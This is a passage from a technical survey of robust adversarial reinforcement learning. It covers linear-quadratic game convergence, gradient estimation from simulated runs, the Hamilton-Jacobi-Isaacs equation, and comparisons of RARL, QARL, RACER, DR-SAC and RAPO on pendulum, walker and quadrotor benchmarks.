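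| Method | Outer player | What the start must satisfy | Proven rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues, 2019 | adversary | L lies in the projection set, for example L = 0 | 1/N, linear near the saddle point if the set contains it |
| Bu and colleagues | adversary | the agent's problem against L has a stabilising solution | sublinear, or quadratic with a quasi-Newton step |
| Bu and colleagues | agent | the adversary's problem against K has a stabilising solution | sublinear, or quadratic with a quasi-Newton step |
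| Zhang and colleagues, 2020 | agent | K is robustly stabilising | 1/N, faster near the saddle point |

Initialisation is much easier with the adversary in the outer loop. If the agent can stabilise the system and Q is positive definite, L = 0 satisfies the condition of Bu and colleagues. The first inner problem is then the plain LQR, which needs only a stabilising gain to start. In the scalar example, Bu and colleagues' quasi-Newton method, which also uses the curvature of the value, takes L from 0 to 0.8771 in one step and to 0.8834 in two.

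One drawback of the easier start is that the agent's gains during training may not be robustly stabilising. With a disturbance penalty of 1, for instance, the method begins with the LQR gain, against which an adversary could force an infinite cost. Such a gain may be dangerous if training runs on real hardware.

The other drawback appears below the critical price, where the convergence theorem doesn't apply because it assumes that a saddle point exists. At a price of 0.8, the same quasi-Newton steps from L = 0 still converge smoothly to K ≈ −6.04 and L ≈ 2.52, the stationary pair that isn't a saddle point. Only a check of the positivity condition reveals the error. With the agent in the outer loop, the same mistake shows up immediately, because no robustly stabilising starting gain exists.

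### Learning from simulated runs

All these results assume exact gradients. The 2021 paper by Zhang and colleagues replaces them with estimates from simulated runs, for games with a fixed number of steps and random noise. To estimate a gradient, the algorithm adds a small random change to a gain, runs the system, and multiplies the resulting cost by the direction of the change. The average of these products over many runs, suitably scaled, approximates the gradient. The algorithm estimates Σ_KL from separate runs with the unchanged gains to avoid an additional bias.

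The algorithm doesn't require A, B or C as inputs, but it needs a simulator in which it can apply any disturbance and observe the cost. To solve the risk-sensitive problem through the equivalent game, the designer must also know the covariance of the noise. Zhang and colleagues consider this reasonable when the system and the noise can be studied separately, as with a wind turbine and past records of the wind.

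The double loop is safe with exact steps because they never raise the worst-case cost. Estimation errors can make a step raise it, and many small errors might carry the gain out of the robustly stabilising set. The proof therefore allows the worst-case cost to rise above its starting value by a limited amount, chosen so that at least half of the initial margin in the positivity condition remains. With enough runs per step, the worst-case cost stays within this limit throughout training with high probability. The guarantee again requires the initial gains to be robust, meaning that the adversary's problem against them has a finite solution.

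The inner loop needs on the order of ε⁻² runs, ignoring logarithmic factors, to bring the adversary's payoff within ε of its maximum. The outer loop needs on the order of ε⁻⁵ queries to bring the average squared natural gradient below ε, so halving ε multiplies the number of queries by 32. Each query uses a different perturbed gain and requires its own fully trained adversary, which must be trained to an accuracy of about ε² when ε is small. That takes about ε⁻⁴ runs per query, so the total is roughly ε⁻⁹ runs. This is a proven upper bound, and far fewer runs may be enough in practice. Zhang and colleagues know of no lower bound that applies to the outer problem.

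The simulations use a system with three state variables, five time steps and a disturbance penalty weight of 5. With exact gradients, the double-loop method converged both from a start with a margin of about 0.50 in the positivity condition and from one with a margin of only 0.02. For the natural gradient, the second start needed an outer step about twelve times smaller. In other constructed cases, simpler schemes diverged even with exact gradients. These included taking a few adversary steps per agent step and updating both players simultaneously with a much faster adversary.

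Cui and colleagues study the effect of errors more directly, for a double-loop method in the risk-sensitive problem. They prove that if the error in each update is small enough, the gain converges to a neighbourhood of the optimum whose size depends on the size of the errors. Their method, too, starts from a gain that meets the H-infinity condition.

The scalar system shows why moderate errors need not accumulate. Suppose that a faulty update moves the gain from K\* to −5.2025, an error of 0.29. An exact Gauss-Newton step from there moves the gain to −5.527, reducing the error to 0.03. However, an error of more than about 0.55 in the same direction carries the gain past −4.95, where the adversary's problem has no solution and the next update cannot be computed.

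## How far the linear results carry to neural policies and nonlinear systems

The bounds and convergence proofs for K\* rely on linear dynamics and quadratic costs, which RARL's walking robots don't have. Part of the theory still holds near a steady operating point, such as an upright pendulum or a hovering drone. Further away, finding the value of the game requires solving a much harder equation. For neural policies, most of the evidence comes from experiments.

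### Near an operating point

Suppose the dynamics are a smooth function, x(t+1) = f(x(t), u(t), w(t)), and the system stays at the target when neither player acts. At the target, the first derivatives of f give A, B and C, and the second derivatives of the cost give Q, Ru and Rw. These matrices define an LQ game. If it meets the positivity condition, x'Px is the leading term in the value of the nonlinear game near the target, and −K\*x is the leading term in the agent's best policy.

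Adding a cubic term to the scalar system shows how quickly the approximation wears off:

x(t+1) = 2.7x(t) + 0.5x(t)³ − 0.45u(t) − 0.15w(t)

With a disturbance penalty weight of 2.0736, the value function up to fourth order is 33.97x² + 12.4x⁴. The fourth-order term adds 0.4% to the quadratic term at x = 0.1 and 37% at x = 1.

The cubic term acts like an error of 0.5x² in A. K\* tolerates errors up to 0.773, so without a disturbance it returns the state to the target from any starting point within about 1.24 of it. For the LQR gain, that distance is about 1.13. If the state starts beyond the distance for the gain in use, it grows without limit.

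The cubic term also limits the size of disturbance each controller can withstand. In the linear system under K\*, a constant disturbance of any size moves the state to a new resting point. With the cubic term, the state diverges if the constant disturbance exceeds about 2.47 under K\*, or 1.86 under the LQR gain.

Every robustly stabilising gain keeps some local guarantee of this kind. The strict inequality in the bounded real lemma leaves a margin proportional to the squared size of x and w, and the nonlinear terms are smaller than that margin close enough to the target. The lemma doesn't give the size of the region where this holds, and finding it requires a bound on the nonlinear terms. A walking robot is harder to analyse because it never rests at an operating point and its dynamics change abruptly whenever a foot hits the ground.

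### The Hamilton-Jacobi-Isaacs equation

Away from the operating point, the value is a function V(x) that need not be quadratic. In discrete time, the one-step equation of the game keeps its form, with V in place of x'Px. In continuous time, let the state change at the rate a(x) + B(x)u + C(x)w. The equation is then

min over u of max over w of [ x'Qx + u'Ru u − w'Rw w + ∇V'(a + Bu + Cw) ] = 0

where ∇V is the gradient of V. This is the Hamilton-Jacobi-Isaacs (HJI) equation. The last term is the rate at which the future cost changes, and under optimal play it exactly offsets the cost of the present moment. The best actions are u = −½Ru⁻¹B'∇V and w = ½Rw⁻¹C'∇V, and substituting them gives

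x'Qx + ∇V'a − ¼∇V'(B Ru⁻¹B' − C Rw⁻¹C')∇V = 0

The HJI equation contains the two players' terms as the same difference that appears in the game Riccati equation. If the dynamics are linear and V is x'Px, the HJI equation becomes the continuous-time version of that Riccati equation.

For a nonlinear system, the unknown is a function V instead of a matrix P. For a quadrotor with 12 state variables, P has 78 distinct entries, but a table of V with 20 values per variable would need about 4 × 10¹⁵. In *Robust Deterministic Policy Gradient for Disturbance Attenuation*, Lee and Lee (2025) list several ways to approximate the solution, including power series, local linearisation and neural networks, and they consider all of them computationally demanding.

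The proof of the cost bound survives without change. Take any policy and any function V that is never negative, and suppose that for every x and w

V(x) ≥ cost − w'Rw w + V(x⁺)

where x⁺ is the next state. Adding up the steps shows, as before, that the total cost is at most V(x(0)) plus the price-weighted energy of the disturbance. Nothing in this argument needs linearity, and V doesn't have to solve the HJI equation exactly.

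Claims about neural policies rest on tests because the inequality is hard to check for them. In the linear case, checking it means computing the eigenvalues of a matrix. A neural critic only approximates V at the states and disturbances that came up in training. If it violates the inequality by up to ε per step, the bound grows by up to ε at every step, or by up to 100ε in total with a discount factor of 0.99. At states that training never reached, the violation could be of any size. The critic also estimates the value against only one learned adversary, which may do little damage because it learned badly.

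### Adversaries that start out random

The double-loop method for the LQ game starts from a robustly stabilising gain. Deep versions of RARL start without anything comparable, because a neural network with random weights usually can't keep a robot upright. An adversary that learns quickly against such an agent is in much the same position as the adversary facing K = −4.6 in the scalar system, where pushing harder always helped the adversary.

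Reddi, Tölle and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning via Bounded Rationality Curricula*, cite the instability of RARL in linear-quadratic problems as one reason to change the training. Their method, QARL, rewards both players for the entropy, or randomness, of their actions. At a temperature α, the adversary picks each action with a probability proportional to exp(payoff/α). Its actions are purely random at very high temperatures, and it becomes fully rational as the temperature goes to zero. QARL starts with a high temperature and lowers it as the agent's performance allows.

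This resembles starting the LQ game with a high disturbance penalty and then lowering it, but temperature and the penalty have different effects. In the LQ game, an adversary with temperature α draws its push from a Gaussian with mean −L\*x and covariance (α/2)(Rw − C'PC)⁻¹. A higher temperature therefore adds noise without weakening the average push, and the agent's best gain stays the same. Against an agent with gain K = −4.6, the exponential doesn't define a probability distribution at any temperature, because the payoff has no maximum. RARL differs because it caps the adversary's force. A completely random adversary therefore chooses uniformly from the allowed range, and its average push is zero.

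Reddi and colleagues report that their method performs better than RARL and is more robust on simulated walking and navigation tasks. A later comparison by another group, described below, found a smaller difference.

### Training a disturbance player

Lee and Lee's 2025 method is the closest to the LQ game. It penalizes the adversary's disturbance w by η²w'w, which corresponds to a penalty weight of Rw = η²I. Both players learn with a variant of deep deterministic policy gradient (DDPG), an actor-critic method for continuous actions, and take a gradient step after every simulated step.

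The algorithm also adjusts the disturbance penalty parameter η. It raises η when the estimated value of the game is positive and lowers it when the value is negative, since a value of at most zero would mean that the cost is at most η² times the disturbance energy. In the LQ game, the value x'Px is positive for every η unless the system starts at the target, so this rule would keep raising η and the controller would approach the LQR controller. On the quadrotor, η can settle because the cost includes a fixed bonus for every step of flight. But with that bonus, a negative value no longer guarantees a limit on how much the controller amplifies the wind.

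The test used a simulated Crazyflie 2.0, a small quadrotor, which had to follow three paths in random wind. The baselines were the standard algorithms DDPG, TD3, soft actor-critic (SAC) and proximal policy optimization (PPO). They trained with random wind of up to 5 m/s because stronger wind kept them from learning a usable policy. With test winds of up to 5 m/s, the average cost on the first path was −9.20 for the robust method and −7.63 for DDPG, the best baseline. With winds of up to 20 m/s, it was −5.04 ± 3.90 for the robust method and 0.18 for both DDPG and SAC. DDPG stayed closer to the path in light wind, at about 0.12 metres against 0.17 for the robust method, but the robust method stayed closer in the strongest wind.

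Those results show robustness only to wind. Lee and Lee didn't vary the quadrotor itself, so they didn't test robustness to a wrong mass or a weak motor. The baselines also never trained in strong wind, so part of the gain may come from the wider range of disturbances in training rather than from how the adversary chose them.

In their 2026 paper on the cost-to-disturbance ratio, Lee and Lee blame RARL's instability on adversaries that learn faster than the agent. Their remedy leaves the direction of the agent's update alone and changes only the adversary's. If J₁ is the accumulated cost and J₂ the accumulated squared disturbance, the adversary follows the gradient of log(J₁/J₂), which points the same way as

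∇J₁ − (J₁/J₂)∇J₂

This is the update for an adversary whose penalty weight equals the current ratio. The weight is high when the agent is weak and J₁ is large, and it falls as the agent improves. The linear theory supports much the same schedule.

When the system starts away from the target, it incurs some cost even without a disturbance, so the ratio goes to infinity as the adversary's disturbance shrinks to zero. To keep the ratio finite, the algorithm adds 1 to both J₁ and J₂ when it scales the two gradients. The paper does not claim an H-infinity guarantee, because the ratio describes one trained pair of policies rather than the worst disturbance.

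Lee and Lee trained every method with 20 random seeds on a single and a double pendulum, each on a cart. They then removed the learned adversary and tested the methods under either a constant force or changed masses. The table gives average costs on the single pendulum; lower costs are better.

| Training | No force | Constant force of 6 | Worst combination of masses |
|---|---|---|---|
| No perturbation | 0.61 | 28.76 | 19.40 |
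| Random masses | 0.78 | 53.59 | 11.78 |
| Random forces | 1.45 | 41.01 | 39.23 |
| RARL | 0.59 | 28.48 | 21.85 |
| Cost-to-disturbance ratio | 1.91 | 34.14 | 16.67 |

The ratio method isn't the best in any column. Policies trained on random masses do best on changed masses, as one would expect, since their training included the same kind of change as the test.

On the double pendulum, the ratio method had the lowest cost at every force. At a force of 4, its cost was 2.63 and RARL's was 5.13. The pendulum fell in 8% of episodes with the ratio method and in at least 54% with every baseline in the main comparison. At a force of 6, beyond the adversary's training limit of 5, the gap with RARL was smaller, with costs of 7.29 for the ratio method and 8.01 for RARL. The ratio method also had the lowest cost in eight of the nine mass combinations.

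Random forces were a strong baseline, beating RARL's learned adversary at forces up to 2 and in eight of the nine mass combinations. Pinto and colleagues did not make this comparison in 2017. The ratio method did better than random forces under a constant force, with a cost of 0.62 against 2.54 at a force of 2. Averaged over the mass combinations, though, the difference between the two was within the variation between seeds.

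On the nominal double pendulum model, the ratio method had a cost of 0.08, and plain DDPG's cost was about 30 times higher. No robust policy can beat the optimal policy on the nominal model, so DDPG was still far from solving the undisturbed task after its 100,000 training steps. Some of the ratio method's advantage under perturbation therefore probably comes from better learning in general, not from robustness.

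Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning with Risk Sensitivity and Critic Consistency Regularization*, describe a related problem with RARL on a simulated walking task. The adversary kept knocking the agent into states with a low torso and almost no speed, where the agent learned little. Their method, RACER, penalises the adversary whenever the agent is already in danger, which for the walker means a torso height below 1.2, a loss of uprightness or too high a speed. Someone has to choose such thresholds for each task.

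This remedy penalizes the adversary for the state rather than for its disturbance. It could work in the scalar system, because an extra penalty of more than about 9.5 times the squared state would give the adversary a finite best response to K = −4.6. But the penalty applies only to the adversary, so the game is no longer zero-sum, and the saddle-point inequality, which protects the agent against every disturbance, no longer follows.

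The second part of RACER addresses errors in the estimated values. SAC trains two critics and uses the lower estimate to avoid overestimating the value. Adversarial pushes widen the gap between the two estimates, and the lower one then falls too far below the true value. RACER adds a small penalty on the squared difference between them. The exact linear methods don't have this problem, but the versions that estimate gradients also need the error in each update to be small.

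Wu and colleagues built RACER on top of QARL and tested it on four tasks with five seeds each. In one test, they froze each trained agent and trained a new adversary against it. The table shows the agent's average return, where higher is better, and the standard deviation across seeds.

| Task | RARL | QARL | RACER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walker-Run | 258 ± 50 | 254 ± 47 | 300 ± 47 |
| Hopper-Stand | 153 ± 112 | 145 ± 196 | 190 ± 191 |
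| Cheetah-Run | 268 ± 52 | 293 ± 42 | 310 ± 27 |
| Cartpole-Balance | 497.8 ± 1.2 | 498.3 ± 0.6 | 498.5 ± 0.3 |

RACER has the highest average on all four tasks, but with five seeds the evidence is weak. Its lead over RARL on Walker-Run is about 1.4 standard errors. QARL does not clearly beat RARL on any task. On Cartpole-Balance, all three methods score close to the maximum of 500.

The other test removed the adversary and changed masses, friction and joint damping, and RACER again did best overall. This test is more relevant to model mismatch. Wu and colleagues also varied the weight on critic disagreement. A weight of 10⁻⁴ beat QARL on every task, 10⁻³ lost to it on every task, and 10⁻² beat it again, which looks more like noise between seeds than an effect of the weight.

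These methods weaken or penalise the adversary instead of training it to a full best response before each small step by the agent, as the double-loop method does. That is reasonable when training starts from a poor policy, because the double-loop proof covers only agents that are already robust.

### Limiting the divergence from the nominal dynamics

The variational formula lets an algorithm that limits the KL divergence leave out the second player. *DR-SAC* (Cui, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) applies this to SAC. For every state and action, the adversary may choose any distribution of the next state within a KL ball of radius δ around the nominal one. The earlier formula for a KL ball turns each choice into a search for the best τ. Searching separately for each state and action is slow, so DR-SAC trains one network to predict τ for all of them. On the pendulum, training took less than 2% as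 long as with the exact calculation and gave about the same robustness.

DR-SAC learns offline from a fixed dataset. The formula requires averaging an exponential over possible next states, but the dataset usually has only one next state for each state and action. A variational autoencoder (VAE), a network that generates random samples resembling its training data, supplies more next states.

DR-SAC trains no second policy, so the alternating failures of the LQ game can't occur. But most of the simulators in the tests are deterministic, and a KL ball around a deterministic transition contains no other model. The ball in DR-SAC surrounds the VAE's distribution instead, so the method presumably protects against whatever variation the VAE happens to generate. As in the linear case, a fixed radius covers a parameter error only near the target. For example, in the scalar system with noise of variance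 σ² added to each step, a ball of radius 0.5 contains the model with A = 3.0 only while the state is within about 3.3σ of the target.

The tests changed the dynamics and added noise to observations and actions. When the pendulum's length changed by 20%, DR-SAC did 35% better than SAC. On a lunar landing task with engine power reduced by 20%, DR-SAC averaged a reward of 240, while every other method fell below 180. With power reduced by 30%, its reward was 9.8 times that of SAC, although ratios of rewards exaggerate differences when the lower reward is near zero. On HalfCheetah, with damping changed by up to 50%, DR-SAC's reward stayed above 6,300 while SAC's dropped below 5,950. The comparison included no method with a trained adversary. Cui and colleagues prove convergence only for a finite set of actions, but all the experiments used continuous actions.

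Kim and Sreenath (2026), in *Robust Adversarial Policy Optimization Under Dynamics Uncertainty*, handle deterministic simulators differently. Their method, RAPO, runs many copies of the simulator with different physical parameters, such as mass and friction. The copies produce different next states, which gives the spread that the KL divergence requires.

RAPO applies the variational formula twice. At each step, a network predicts how strongly to weight the worse next states, subject to a divergence limit. RAPO then weights each copy of the simulator in proportion to exp(−βh), where h is the agent's estimated value in that copy and a second divergence limit determines β. The agent therefore practises more on the copies where it does badly. Gravell and colleagues combined random parameters with an adversary in the linear case for a similar reason. The random parameters give the adversary errors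 that resemble real ones.

Because a KL adversary can't add new outcomes, RAPO's theory doesn't cover a mass 50% above nominal if every training copy has a mass within 20% of nominal. Good results at that mass show how the policy generalises. Kim and Sreenath tested this on Walker2d, scaling mass, inertia, friction and motor torque from 0.5 to 1.5 times nominal, with a training range of 0.8 to 1.2. Inside the training range, RAPO performed about as well as PPO. Outside it, RAPO kept high returns while PPO collapsed and RARL was unstable. Friction above nominal made no difference to any version of RAPO, so that half of the friction test is not very informative.

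The second task was to control a quadrotor with a weight hanging from a cable. Training used weights of up to 0.25 kg and cables of up to 0.5 metres. The harder test raised these to 0.5 kg and 1 metre, with random forces and torques over twice the training range.

| Method | Crashes in the harder test | Error in the harder test (cm) | Error within training range (cm) |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAPO | 0% | 9.4 | 7.6 |
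| PPO with random parameters | 12% | 14.6 | 7.8 |
| EPOpt, which trains on the worst cases | 16% | 13.9 | 9.1 |
| RARL | 25% | 15.2 | 8.4 |
| PPO | 40% | 18.2 | 7.5 |

RAPO lost almost nothing within the training range and had the smallest error outside it. The errors exclude crashed runs, which favours the methods that crashed often, so the real gap is probably wider. The number of runs is unclear, because Kim and Sreenath say the crash rates come from 20 episodes, but 20 episodes can't produce rates of 12% or 16%.

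When this task was tested with a heavier weight and a longer cable, RARL, which trained against an adversary's forces, crashed twice as often as PPO trained with randomly varied weights and cables. PPO did better even though the test went well beyond the variations in its training.
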